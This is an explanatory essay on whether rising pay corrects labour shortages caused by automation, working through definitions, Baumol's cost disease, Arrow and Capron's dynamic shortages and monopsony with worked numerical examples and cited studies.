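# Would markets correct a labour shortage caused by automation?

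## What a labour shortage is and how automation can cause one

A labour shortage exists when employers want to hire more workers, at the pay they offer, than are qualified and willing to work for it. An economy can have too few workers for some jobs and too many for others at the same time. Public debate about automation, the transfer of work from people to machines and software, usually concerns the surplus, but automation may also contribute to the shortages. For example, software may take over the work of bookkeepers and claims handlers while hospitals and building firms are short of staff, partly as a result of automation.

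People use "labour shortage" to mean several things, and the common argument that markets correct a shortage caused by automation is about only one of them. In that argument, employers who cannot find staff raise pay, the higher pay draws people out of the occupations that machines have taken over, and the posts fill.

### Supply, demand and the pay that balances them

Labour supply is the number of people willing and able to do a kind of work at each level of pay. Labour demand is the number employers want to hire at each level. When pay rises, more people offer to do the work, but employers want to hire fewer because some of the work is no longer worth what it costs. The equilibrium wage is the level of pay at which the two numbers match.

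Suppose the hospitals in a region offer nurses $30 an hour. At that wage they want 1,000 nurses but only 900 are willing to work, so they are 100 short. At $33 they would want only 950, and 950 nurses would be willing to work. The shortage exists because the hospitals offer less than $33. In *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) also measure a shortage as the gap between the number of workers employers want and the number willing to work at the going wage, and they add that the gap has to last.

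An elasticity measures how strongly the supply of workers, or employers' demand for them, responds to pay. The supply elasticity is the percentage change in the number of workers in an occupation when its pay rises by 1%. In the example, a 10% pay rise adds 50 nurses to 900, or 5.6%, so the supply elasticity is about 0.56. The demand elasticity is the percentage fall in the number of workers employers want when pay rises by 1%. The hospitals cut 50 of 1,000 posts, or 5%, in response to the same 10% rise, so the demand elasticity is 0.5. Supply elasticity is low in occupations such as surgery, where new workers take years to train however much pay rises. It is higher for delivery drivers, who need only a licence and a few days' practice.

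The two elasticities together determine how far pay must rise to close a gap and how much of the gap new workers fill. Of the 100 missing nurses, 50 arrived and the hospitals stopped wanting the other 50. Both changes count towards ending the shortage, although only the first gives patients more nurses. Some level of pay will therefore end almost any shortage, if only because employers give up, so it is close to true by definition that higher pay would end a shortage.

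### Scarcity, unmet need and complaint

Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, draws on a 1957 study by the economists David Blank and George Stigler, who found people using "shortage" in three senses. The first is a social sense, in which there are fewer doctors or teachers than some standard requires, such as a maximum class size. The second is that employers want more workers at the going wage than are available. The third, which Blank and Stigler preferred, is that the number of workers available grows more slowly than the number employers want at the salaries of the recent past.

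Expensive plumbers are scarce, but there is no shortage of them if households and firms willing to pay the going rate can hire one. The Cato Institute's *There Is No Labor Shortage* makes this point about American fibre-optic installers. Telecommunications line installers and repairers earn a median of $70,500 a year, 40% above the average for all US wage earners. The high pay is already drawing in people from other industries, including some from office work, and employers who offer it can fill their jobs.

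A village that cannot afford a doctor has an unmet need but not a labour shortage, because it has no vacant post. Higher pay for doctors makes the village worse off, since the salary becomes even harder to afford. If the health ministry then funds a post at the standard salary and nobody suitable applies for a year, the village has a shortage. Barnow and colleagues think policy should attend to both conditions, because where a government sets pay low, the market may balance and still supply fewer workers than society would like.

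Claimed shortages are harder to classify, because employers complain about hiring for many reasons. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where Are the Robots?* argued that fear of automation distracted Americans from a real lack of blue-collar workers. Its evidence included a 2019 survey in which 38% of respondents from mostly blue-collar industries reported that labour shortages hurt their profits, compared with 8% from mostly white-collar ones. But raising pay to fill every post also reduces a firm's profits, so the responses are equally consistent with scarcity and shortage.

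An unfilled nursing post may or may not be a sign of a shortage. If it has been open for three weeks while the hospital interviews, it is ordinary turnover, which every healthy market has. If the ward turned down qualified nurses because it hoped to find someone with ten years' experience, willing and qualified workers were available, though Veneri notes that employers used to choosing among many candidates often call this a shortage too. If hospitals across the region have the money to fill posts at $30 an hour, advertise for months and still attract too few qualified people, there is a shortage, even if the hospitals caused it by offering too little pay.

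Statistics are of limited help in identifying labour shortages. Veneri checked 68 American occupations during the expansion of 1992 to 1997 for employment growth at least 50% faster than average, pay growth at least 30% faster than average, and unemployment at least 30% below average. Seven occupations met all three criteria. For special education teachers, the figures matched school districts' reports of a shortage. Their number rose by 43.8% and their weekly earnings by 24%, against 13% for all occupations, and their unemployment rate averaged 1.6%. For the other six, which included dental hygienists and pilots, Veneri could find no reports of a shortage. The test would also miss a shortage that persists because employers do not raise pay, since it requires pay to rise quickly. That kind of shortage is the most difficult to reconcile with the argument that markets correct shortages themselves.

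Barnow and colleagues used interviews instead. They chose four occupations with a history of reported shortages (home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers) and found no shortage in any of them at the time, though the deep recession probably explains much of that. They also concluded that no precise line divides a shortage from a merely tight market.

### Unemployment and shortage together

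A labour shortage occurs in a particular occupation and place, while the unemployment rate covers a whole economy. A claims handler who has lost her job cannot take a nursing job in her own town without years of training, and a nurse at the other end of the country may be unable to afford a house there. Jobs can therefore stay vacant for a long time even when there are just as many people out of work.

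*From symptoms to solutions*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that in 2022 nearly every sector would have needed jobseekers from other sectors to fill its vacancies, up from about half of sectors in 2019. In information technology and professional services, about 6% of vacancies would have stayed open even if every unemployed person from those sectors had found a job in them. In 2010, the unemployed outnumbered the vacancies in most sectors. The chapter also reports that after the 2008 financial crisis both the United States and the euro area had more vacancies at a given rate of unemployment than before, partly because workers' skills did not match the jobs available.

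Both conditions are present now. The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) reports that the median member country's unemployment rate rose from 5.4% to 5.7% in the year to May 2026. Yet there were more vacancies per unemployed person in early 2026 than in most of the decade before the pandemic. That ratio, which economists call labour market tightness, does not measure pay, so a high value is consistent with a shortage in the strict sense but does not establish one.

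### Demand moves to the work that remains

Automation can cause a labour shortage in four ways. It can shift demand towards the work that machines have not taken over. It can also reduce the number of people available to do that work, in three ways. Workers displaced by automation may leave the labour force. New entrants may avoid an occupation or find no junior post to start in. People with income from other sources may stop working.

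The shift in demand has the best-developed theory. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into activities where output per worker keeps growing and activities where it hardly can, because the labour itself is what the customer is buying. Customers don't care how many hours of labour went into an air conditioner, but a half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would object to reducing it.

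Take 100 workers, of whom 50 make goods and 50 provide care. Each produces one unit, and people consume goods and care in fixed proportion, one unit of each. Now machines double the output of each goods worker. If all 50 stayed, there would be 100 units of goods and only 50 of care, and half the goods would be useless. To keep the proportion, the number of care workers must be twice the number of goods workers, which means 66.7 in care and 33.3 in goods. Baumol's general formula is

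care workers = L × K × g ÷ (1 + K × g)

where L is the total number of workers, K is the starting ratio of care workers to goods workers (1 in this case), and g is the factor by which output per goods worker has grown.

| Output per goods worker | Workers in goods | Workers in care | Units of each consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

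Consumption of goods and care can never exceed 100 units each, however productive goods workers become, because producing 100 units of care would take every worker. Care also becomes more expensive. Baumol assumed that pay in both sectors rises at the same rate as output per worker in goods. When that output doubles, pay doubles, so a unit of goods costs the same as before and a unit of care costs twice as much. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

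The result depends on people wanting care almost regardless of its price. If they had kept spending the same share of their income on care and on goods, care would have kept its 50 workers and 50 units of output while goods output doubled, and nobody would have needed to move between the two. When customers can easily do without a product or service, the work of providing it shrinks. Baumol's examples were hand-worked furniture, made-to-measure clothes and grand houses full of servants. The mechanism is therefore a reason to expect shortages in work such as nursing and teaching, but not in crafts such as pottery.

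Baumol's model itself does not contain a shortage either. Goods employers need 16.7 fewer workers, care employers need 16.7 more, and in the model those workers move from goods to care. A shortage appears when they do not move. If none of them moved, care would still produce 50 units, people would want only 50 units of goods to go with them, and 25 workers could make those goods. The other 25 goods workers would be idle, care would be short of staff, and nobody would consume more than before automation.

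Where the state pays for the care, the same pressure can end in unmet need. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union with tax-funded public services that depend heavily on labour. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percentage points of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 in public services. Public services would have to grow by 11.3% to keep up with what households want, but at existing tax rates they can grow by only 7.3% before the deficit widens. Most of the strain comes from income shifting from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. The cost disease itself raises the deficit by less than 0.1% of value added. The labour market in this model always balances, so if a government declined to fund some services, the unmet need would not show up as vacancies.

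### Workers leave, or never arrive

The other routes affect the supply of labour. The simplest is that displaced workers leave the labour force. A goods worker of 58 who loses her job may retire early, or stop looking for work because the nearest care home is two hours away. If ten of the displaced workers in the example left the labour force, 90 workers would remain, 60 in care and 30 in goods, and consumption of each would be 60 units instead of 66.7.

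Every occupation needs new entrants to replace the people who retire. In an occupation with 1,000 workers spread evenly over 40-year careers, 25 retire each year. If the yearly intake falls to half that number, the occupation has 875 workers after a decade, although nobody has lost a job. Young people may stay away because they expect machines to take the work before they earn back the cost of their training. Others may want to enter but find that software does the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn, so employers still want experienced staff but beginners have no way to gain experience. There is little evidence that this is already happening on a large scale. The OECD finds that young graduates have been doing progressively worse relative to other workers since before the pandemic, but says language models have played only a limited part so far.

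The last way automation can cause a shortage is by raising some people's incomes. People tend to work less when they are richer, which economists call the income effect. Their reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they will take a job, also rises. Automation moves income from wages towards the owners of machines and software. Those owners, and anyone who receives public payments funded by taxes on them, can afford to turn down work they would once have accepted. They still want nurses and plumbers, so the supply of workers falls while demand holds up.

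It is unclear how much automation has added to labour shortages so far, and the best cross-country evidence is mixed. In the OECD working paper *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?*, Dorville, Filippucci and Marcolin (2025) compared labour market tightness across 26 countries and 34 sectors. They found that digitalisation and the shift away from fossil fuels raised tightness, while population ageing raised it only over time. Import competition and the spread of AI that substitutes for labour lowered it.

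That last finding is unsurprising in a sector that replaces staff with software, since it has fewer posts to advertise. Baumol's mechanism would produce a shortage in other sectors, and comparing more exposed sectors with less exposed ones is a poor way to detect it. According to the OECD chapter, the analysis covers 2010 to 2019, before language models came into wide use. The paper is therefore good evidence against the idea that automation tightens every labour market it affects, but weak evidence about whether automation shifts demand from one kind of work to another.

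### While human work is still wanted

All of this assumes that employers still want people to do some work. Jones and Tonetti call such work a "weak link" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If the tasks in an economy complement one another, as goods and care do in the example, output depends on the slowest task, and rapid progress in the others makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In one of their simulations, people keep a small set of tasks permanently, and labour's share of national income eventually rises to 100%. In another, machines take over every task and labour's share falls to zero.

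Restrepo (2025) describes the second kind of future in *We Won't be Missed*. Once computing systems can do every kind of work and computing power is abundant, machines do all the work on which growth depends. People may still have jobs, but nobody will pay them more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. A hospital that could not hire enough nurses at that pay would install machines instead, which would end the shortage. The argument assumes that enough computing power can substitute for anything a human carer offers, including company. If some patients would refuse a machine at any price, this limit on pay would not apply to their nurses, and a shortage of nurses would remain possible.

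## The argument that higher pay ends the shortage

Economists who otherwise disagree tell employers who complain of a labour shortage to offer more money. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, did so in a CEPR (2016) commentary on a newspaper report about small businesses that could not fill low-skilled jobs. One roofer in the report was paying most of his workers over $20 an hour. Baker replied that roofing is dangerous, and that the minimum wage would have been almost $19 by then if it had kept up with productivity since the late 1960s. Farmworkers, another group said to be scarce, earned $11. Baker accepted that some of these businesses could not survive if they paid more, but argued that in a market economy such businesses close and their workers move to firms where their labour produces more.

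In a July 2021 essay for the economics website Econlib, the free-market economist Pierre Lemieux wrote that labour can become expensive but cannot run short unless a government caps pay. He argued that employers who claim to need workers have usually decided that the workers are not worth what they would cost. His examples include a casino in Oklahoma that offered new staff $1,000 to sign up and another $1,000 to stay, and hired hundreds of people in under 90 days. In *Is A Great Labor Shortage Coming?* (2006), the Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman doubted forecasts that the retirement of the baby boomers would leave the United States short of workers. He argued that if a shortage did come, the country should let pay rise and not try to keep labour costs low.

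Petroleum engineering is a harder case than casino work because entrants need years of study rather than a little training. The think tank Michigan Future reports the labour researcher Hal Salzman's account of a shortage of these engineers, which arose when oil exploration grew faster than their supply. Employers offered more money, more people became petroleum engineers, and the shortage ended. In information technology, where employers also complained of a shortage, Salzman found that pay after inflation was about the same as in 1999.

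Automation seems to strengthen the argument, because it can create recruits along with the shortage. When software takes over claims handling, the people who did that work lose their wage, so a nursing or building job becomes more attractive to them even before its pay rises. In Baumol's example of goods and care, care employers lack exactly as many workers as goods employers no longer need. Higher pay in care then only has to attract people who already have a reason to move.

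Baker went further and treated a shortage of low-skilled workers as evidence that robots were not taking jobs. That conclusion would follow only if people moved freely between occupations and places.

### What the argument assumes

Higher pay brings back the missing workers only if several things are true:

1. Pay in the scarce work rises relative to pay elsewhere.
2. Enough people are able and willing to move into the work for that pay.
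3. They arrive in time to be of use.
4. Workers whom automation displaced earlier are still available.
5. People with income from other sources still want the pay.
6. New entrants expect the work to last, and can get a first job in it.

Supporters of the argument often test for a shortage by checking whether pay is rising. Replying to an article about manufacturers who could not attract good staff, Baker pointed out that hourly pay in manufacturing had risen by 2.1% in a year, slightly less than the average for all workers, which he thought inconsistent with a shortage (quoted in Mother Jones, 2014). The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. labor shortage?* (2021) calls rising wages the "footprint" of a genuine shortage. It suggests that employers who say they cannot find workers should add "at the wages I want to pay".

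Checking whether pay has risen is a good way to test exaggerated complaints of a shortage. But treating flat pay as proof that there is no shortage makes it true by definition that shortages raise pay. In the strict sense of the word, a shortage can exist while pay stays flat, and evidence is needed to establish how often this happens.

Baker also advised manufacturers to hire workers away from their competitors. This can work for one firm but not for all of them, because a welder who changes employers leaves a vacancy behind. To end the shortage, higher pay has to bring people into the occupation or keep people who would have left it. The construction of AI data centres illustrates how higher pay can instead draw workers away from other employers. Fortune (2026) puts the maximum salary of a senior electrician at about $110,000, but reports that those with specialised data-centre knowledge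 can earn up to $300,000. That gives electricians a strong reason to leave house building. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data-centre projects have raised pay in the skilled trades, worsened labour shortages in construction and increased costs for homes and businesses.

People outside these trades seem interested in joining them. According to Quartz, a training scheme for fibre installers drew 35,000 applications in its first week. Yet in December 2026, *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported that firms had been advertising half of their technician jobs for over a month. Being willing to move into a trade is different from being able to do the work, and neither figure shows how many applicants will qualify.

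Some economic models assume that workers can move to new tasks. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, has a default setting in which workers move seamlessly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Growth forecasts that use this setting therefore assume there is no labour shortage. The alternative setting is the opposite extreme, where the tasks that machines cannot do hold back output as much as possible. The model's description treats both settings as simplifications.

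Delay matters because users need the service while the workers are still in training. Lemieux accepts that long production lags are an exception to the rule that higher prices solve shortages. His example is microprocessors, but the exception presumably applies to surgeons too. Delay can also shrink the pool of displaced workers who could retrain. A claims handler who loses her job at 55 might retrain as a care worker that year, but if pay in care rises only when she is 61, she may have retired.

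Income from other sources raises the lowest wage people will accept, but economists disagree about how much. Lemieux thought that the extra unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic had reduced the supply of labour in the United States and made it more expensive. The Economic Policy Institute cites several studies that found extremely limited effects on labour supply, even when the supplement was $600 a week. The benefits were temporary, so people might respond differently to a permanent income from owning machines.

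A new entrant's decision depends on the pay she expects over many years. Suppose a course costs her $60,000 in fees and lost earnings, and the work pays $10,000 a year more than her present job. Ignoring interest, she would recover the cost in six years. If she expects machines to take over the work after four, she would lose $20,000 on the course, and would need an extra $15,000 a year to break even. Higher pay also won't help her if every employer wants someone with experience.

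### Two meanings of "corrected"

People who say that the market will correct a shortage may mean that the gap between posts and workers will close, so that every employer who offers the new rate of pay can hire, or that the number of workers will return to its old level. The gap can close even if the number of workers doesn't recover, because employers give up some posts when pay rises, as the hospitals did in the earlier example.

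Ending the shortage requires only that pay rise enough. The argument's other assumptions, about who can move, how soon and from where, determine how many workers arrive.

A shortage can end mainly because employers' demand for workers falls, as the recent history of American pharmacists shows. Industry representatives told Barnow and colleagues that pharmacists had been scarce when grocery stores were adding pharmacy counters and pharmacies were extending their hours. Pay rose, posts became harder to fill, and demand for pharmacists then declined. The shortage of petroleum engineers also ended after pay rose, but Salzman attributes this to more people entering the profession.

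An Econlib article makes a similar point against the advice to pay more. If a Californian grower raises the wages of tomato pickers and local tomatoes become too expensive, shoppers can buy Mexican ones, and the grower then needs fewer pickers. Employers may also replace workers with machines, which likewise closes the gap by reducing demand for labour. Baker accepted such outcomes, since he expects firms that cannot pay to close as part of how the market works. On teachers, however, he argued from supply. In a CEPR commentary he asked why school districts did not raise pay to win back graduates who had chosen better-paid careers, and noted that a higher wage increases supply. Whether higher pay fills teaching posts or reduces their number depends on the two elasticities introduced earlier.

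### How many of the lost workers return

Take an occupation with 1,000 workers and 1,000 posts. Some workers then leave, so that at the old level of pay supply is s per cent lower. Write ε for the supply elasticity, η for the demand elasticity and w for the percentage by which pay rises. Higher pay attracts ε × w per cent more workers and leads employers to cut η × w per cent of posts. Measured from the starting point,

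change in workers = −s + ε × w

change in posts = −η × w

The gap closes when the two changes are equal. Setting −s + ε × w equal to −η × w and solving for w gives

rise in pay = s ÷ (ε + η)

Since each 1% of extra pay brings in ε per cent more workers, the number who come back is ε × s ÷ (ε + η) per cent of the original workforce. Dividing that by the s per cent who left gives

share of lost workers restored = ε ÷ (ε + η)

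In this approximation, the share of a loss that an occupation recovers does not depend on the size of the loss. An occupation that recovers two thirds of a small loss also recovers two thirds of a large one, although pay has to rise further.

The table applies the formulas to a 20% fall in supply, with a demand elasticity of 1, and to a 20% rise in the number of workers employers want at the old pay. The supply elasticities come from German data in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025). The lowest value for any occupation is 0.3, the highest is 3.8 and the average is 2.1.

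| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay in either case | Share of lost workers restored | Workers after a 20% fall in supply | Workers after a 20% rise in demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 23% | 846 | 1,046 |
| 2.1 | 6.5% | 68% | 935 | 1,135 |
| 3.8 | 4.2% | 79% | 958 | 1,158 |

With the lowest supply elasticity, 200 workers leave, 46 people replace them and employers cancel 154 posts. This ends the shortage, but more than three quarters of the workers who left have not been replaced. With the highest elasticity, 158 people join and employers cancel only 42 posts. Pay rises least when supply is most elastic, so a large pay rise often means that few workers have joined.

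The calculation is nearly the same when demand rises. Employers want 20% more workers at the old pay, but higher pay reduces that number, and employment grows by ε × 20 ÷ (ε + η) per cent. That is 4.6%, 13.5% and 15.8% for the three supply elasticities. The workforce always grows, though by less than employers first wanted. After a fall in supply, it always shrinks unless employers keep every post however high pay rises, or the slightest pay rise attracts an unlimited number of workers.

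Lemieux accepts this distinction. A reader of the 2021 essay objected that the supply of labour had shrunk, so fewer people would have jobs even at higher pay. Lemieux answered that employment would decline if falling supply were the main cause of higher wages, but that the main cause at the time was rising demand. The two agreed on the theory but disagreed about the state of the American economy.

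Automation can raise demand for an occupation and reduce its supply of workers at the same time. If demand rises by d per cent and supply falls by s per cent, then

change in employment = (ε × d − η × s) ÷ (ε + η)

With both at 20% and a demand elasticity of 1, pay rises twice as much as in the table. Employment falls by 10.8% at the lowest supply elasticity but rises by 7.1% at the average and 11.7% at the highest. An occupation can therefore shrink while its pay and the demand for its work rise quickly.

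### How far to trust the numbers

The formulas are approximations for small changes, so they are less accurate for a change of 20%. If the elasticities are constant along the curve, an exact calculation gives restored shares of 21%, 65% and 77%, slightly lower than in the table. At the lowest supply elasticity, pay has to rise by 18.7% rather than 15.4%. These differences matter less than the uncertainty about the elasticities.

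The demand elasticity of 1 is an assumption that fits an employer with a fixed staff budget, such as a hospital with a set grant, which can afford about 1% fewer nurses when each costs 1% more. A firm whose customers can easily go elsewhere would cut more posts. Böhm and colleagues use a value of about 2.1, taken from earlier research. At that value, the restored shares fall to 12.5%, 50% and 64%.

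Employers who can hardly do without the workers have a demand elasticity near zero. At an elasticity of 0.1, even the least responsive occupation recovers about three quarters of its lost workers, but pay must rise by at least half. The argument is strongest in this case, which may include work such as emergency surgery if someone can pay for it. A health service with a fixed budget has a demand elasticity close to 1, however urgently patients need the surgeons.

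A single supply elasticity also combines several of the argument's assumptions. It is low if people cannot qualify, if displaced workers have retired, or if students do not expect the higher pay to last. It usually rises over time as people finish training, so the same occupation may recover a quarter of its losses within a year and much more within ten. The formula gives the result for the period the elasticity describes, but not the changes along the way.

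### Why a smaller workforce can count as a correction

Suppose the occupation in the first row of the table is nursing, and the 1,000 nurses cared for 6,000 patients, six each. After the adjustment, 846 nurses earn about 15% more and care for about seven patients each, and hospitals spend roughly the same on nurses as before. An economist would say the shortage has ended, because every hospital that wants a nurse at the new pay can hire one. But hospitals have no vacancies only because they cancelled the posts, and each patient gets less of a nurse's time.

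Economists have reasons to think this is more than a matter of definition. Higher pay directs the remaining nurses to the employers who value them most, at least as measured by what those employers will pay. It also benefits the nurses. In his essay "Good News: There's a Labor Shortage", discussed in an Econlib article, the economist David Autor welcomed the scarcity of workers after the pandemic because it was raising real wages for the lowest-paid.

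A larger workforce is not always better for a country. In *Labor Market Imbalances*, Freeman criticises a calculation that the United States would need 30 million more workers by 2030 than official projections showed. The calculation assumed that total output should keep growing at its past rate of about 3.1% a year. Freeman thought this was the wrong goal. Enough immigration could achieve it, but output per person and real wages would fall. Output per person and output per hour worked are better measures.

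Freeman's reasoning works less well for a single service. A country with fewer workers may also have fewer people to feed and house, but having fewer nurses does not reduce the number of patients. Nursing per patient, the equivalent of the output per person that Freeman would measure, has therefore fallen. Bidding also favours users with more money. A cosmetic clinic may outbid a public ward for a nurse because its customers are richer, even if the ward's patients need her more.

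Whether the smaller workforce is a good outcome depends partly on why there are fewer nurses. If nurses retired because they could afford to and preferred leisure, they now value their time more, and a society that wants as much nursing as before has to pay more for it. If students stayed away because they wrongly believed that machines would soon do the work, higher pay compensates them for a risk that does not exist. The market would still balance, but accurate information about the future of nursing could bring in more nurses at a lower wage.

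## Whether pay rises when workers are scarce

Markets correct a labour shortage when employers raise pay for posts that stay empty, and raise it faster than employers in other fields. This often happens, but pay can lag for years behind demand that keeps growing, and an employer may find it cheaper to leave a post empty than to pay enough to fill it. In hospitals, schools and home care, a government or an insurer often sets pay and may be slow to change it.

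### How a shortage can last while pay rises

American employers complained through much of the 1950s that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense such a shortage could exist. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, gave an answer that economists still use. A shortage can persist even as pay rises towards the level that would balance the market, because growing demand keeps pushing that level up.

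In their model, employers raise pay in proportion to the gap between posts and workers:

rise in pay per year = k × gap

The gap is a percentage of the workforce, and k measures how quickly employers react to it. If k is 0.25, a gap of 8% makes pay rise by 2% a year.

Suppose that, at unchanged pay, employers want g per cent more workers each year. As before, every 1% rise in pay closes ε + η percentage points of the gap, the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. This gives

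change in the gap per year = g − k × (ε + η) × gap

The gap stops growing when the rise in pay exactly cancels the growth in demand, at

lasting gap = g ÷ (k × (ε + η))

With demand growing by 3% a year, k at 0.25 and the two elasticities adding up to 2, the gap settles at 6%. At that level, pay rises by 1.5% a year, which closes 3 percentage points of the gap each year, as much as new demand adds. If the market starts in balance, the gap reaches 2.4% after one year, 3.8% after two and 5.5% after five. Arrow and Capron called this kind of lasting gap a dynamic shortage.

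| Speed of reaction, k | Lasting gap | Rise in pay per year | Time by which pay lags behind the balancing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.5% | 1 year |
| 0.25 | 6% | 1.5% | 2 years |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1.5% | 5 years |

Pay rises by 1.5% a year in every row because it has to keep up with demand in the long run, whatever the value of k. Slow employers give the same raises as quick ones, only later. An occupation where pay is rising by 1.5% a year more than elsewhere could therefore have a gap of 1.5% or 15%.

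Flat pay is more informative, because in this model any gap between demand and supply makes pay rise. An occupation whose relative pay has not moved for years therefore does not have a dynamic shortage. If it still has unfilled posts, something other than slow reaction is holding pay down.

Arrow and Capron thought engineers' pay responded slowly to a shortage. Many engineers worked under long contracts, a few large firms dominated research and development, and news of better offers spread slowly because engineering jobs differ so much from one another. Firms also take time to raise their offers. A manager advertises at the old salary, takes some months to conclude that nobody suitable will come, and then needs permission to offer more.

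A dynamic shortage persists only if demand keeps growing. If growth stops in the example, half of the gap disappears within about 17 months. A recession can end the shortage faster by reducing demand. In September 1958, *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that some engineers had lost their jobs in the recession and that demand for new graduates had declined. But if machines keep taking over tasks, demand for the remaining work may keep growing, and the gap could last as long as automation continues.

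### Two accounts of the engineer shortage

Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, had already examined the same labour market and found no shortage. Engineers' salaries had fallen since 1929 relative to the earnings of all wage earners and to the incomes of independent professionals such as doctors. Engineers' relative pay rose slightly after the Korean War began in 1950, but not enough to reverse the decline. Blank and Stigler concluded that engineers had become more plentiful, at least up to 1955.

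The two studies disagree partly because they define a shortage differently. Blank and Stigler asked whether the supply of engineers had kept pace with demand at the salaries of the recent past. If it had not, relative pay should have risen, so they could look for a shortage in decades of salary records. Arrow and Capron wanted to explain why employers had vacancies at the salaries they were then offering. Such vacancies depend on whether pay has caught up with the latest growth in demand, which a comparison of 1929 with 1955 does little to show.

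Both accounts can be correct. Universities may have trained so many engineers that engineers' relative pay fell for twenty years, and a sudden rise in military spending may then have left employers short of engineers for two or three years. Arrow and Capron's model also requires pay to rise during a shortage, so the long decline is evidence against a dynamic shortage in the 1940s, and only the small rise after 1950 is consistent with one.

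Other evidence from the period is weaker. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* cites Blank and Stigler's finding that, over eighty years, the number of engineers and chemists grew more than 17 times as much as the whole labour force, and treats this as a sign that there was no shortage. But demand could have grown faster. Many people took the great increase in newspaper advertisements for engineers as evidence of a shortage, as Blank and Stigler noted in *Advertisements for Engineers*, an appendix to the 1957 book. But a firm may advertise more simply because it is growing, or because its staff keep leaving for competitors.

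Some complaints of a shortage were only complaints about price. *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages* quotes Alchian and Arrow's example of the "servant shortage" of the Second World War, when servants' wages rose beyond what many households could pay.

### Employers with power over pay

In Arrow and Capron's account, employers are slow to raise pay but eventually do so. Other employers may leave a post empty rather than raise pay, even when they understand the market.

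Suppose a hospital pays 10 nurses $40 an hour. An eleventh would come for $42, but the hospital cannot pay her more than colleagues who do the same work, so it would have to pay all of them $42. Hiring her would therefore add $62 an hour to the wage bill, $42 for her and $2 for each of the other ten. If her work is worth $60 an hour to the hospital, it leaves the post empty. It would still hire her at $40, and it may advertise the job at that rate all year.

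Economists call a labour market a monopsony when an employer must raise pay to attract more workers and so has power over pay. The word originally meant a market with a single buyer, such as a valley where a mine is the only employer. But a hospital in a large city can have the same power if its nurses dislike long commutes, value their colleagues or do not know what other hospitals pay.

The hospital's vacancy is a labour shortage in the strict sense, and the market gives the hospital no incentive to end it. Pay still responds to demand, though. Suppose that each $2 increase in pay attracts one more nurse, and that the value of a nurse's work rises from $60 to $69. The hospital now hires two more nurses, who cost it $62 and $66 once raises for the existing nurses are included, and stops there because a third would cost $70. Everyone's pay rises from $40 to $44, so a 15% rise in the value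 of the work has raised pay by 10%. The hospital would still like more nurses at $44 than it can find.

If a law or a union agreement sets pay at $46 an hour, the hospital can no longer save money by holding pay down. Thirteen nurses will work at that wage, and each costs the hospital $46 an hour, so it hires all thirteen even if their work is worth only $60 an hour. Under monopsony, a law or union agreement that raises pay can therefore sometimes increase employment, but if it set pay above $60, the hospital would not want any nurses.

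Employers can also avoid the cost by paying more only to new recruits. An agency nurse at $55 an hour is cheaper than an eleventh permanent nurse at $62, as long as the other ten do not demand the same. A signing bonus works similarly. Statistics on basic pay can miss both, so some employers may have responded to a shortage without appearing to.

### How much power employers have

The strength of monopsony depends on how many workers a single employer gains by paying more. Hirsch, Jahn and colleagues (2022), in *The Wage Elasticity of Recruitment*, estimated this from records of full-time workers whom private employers around Hamburg hired between July 2013 and June 2014. They compared the workplace that hired each recruit with all the others in the region that might have done so, 10,134 workplaces in total. They adjusted each workplace's pay for the quality of its workers and accounted for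 its distance from the recruit's home.

They found that a workplace paying 1% more gets about 1.4% more recruits. Earlier research on the same region had found that it also loses about 1.2% fewer of its existing staff. In the long run, a firm that attracts more people and keeps them longer has a larger workforce, so the two effects add up to a supply elasticity of 2.6 for a single employer. In a simple model of monopsony,

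pay = value of the last worker's output × elasticity ÷ (elasticity + 1)

so workers earn 2.6 ÷ 3.6, or 72%, of the value of what the last of them produces. Hirsch and colleagues also found that employers who pay well are choosier, which hides some of the effect of pay on the number of people who want to join. Allowing for this raises the recruitment elasticity to about 2.2 and pay to 77% of the value.

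These estimates are good evidence that ordinary employers have some power over pay and that, contrary to the textbook model, a firm can pay slightly less than others without losing all its staff. They do not show that employers ignore shortages. The study also found that pay has a stronger effect on people who already have a job than on people without one, so an employer that raises pay draws staff largely from other employers.

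The best-known estimate for nurses is much lower. Until the early 1990s, US veterans' hospitals paid nurses on a national scale. The government then told each hospital to match local pay, which gave some nurses large raises and others very little. In *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (2010), Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs compared these hospitals and found a short-run supply elasticity of about 0.1, so a 10% raise brought in only about 1% more nurses. Other hospitals responded by changing their own pay, as the market argument predicts.

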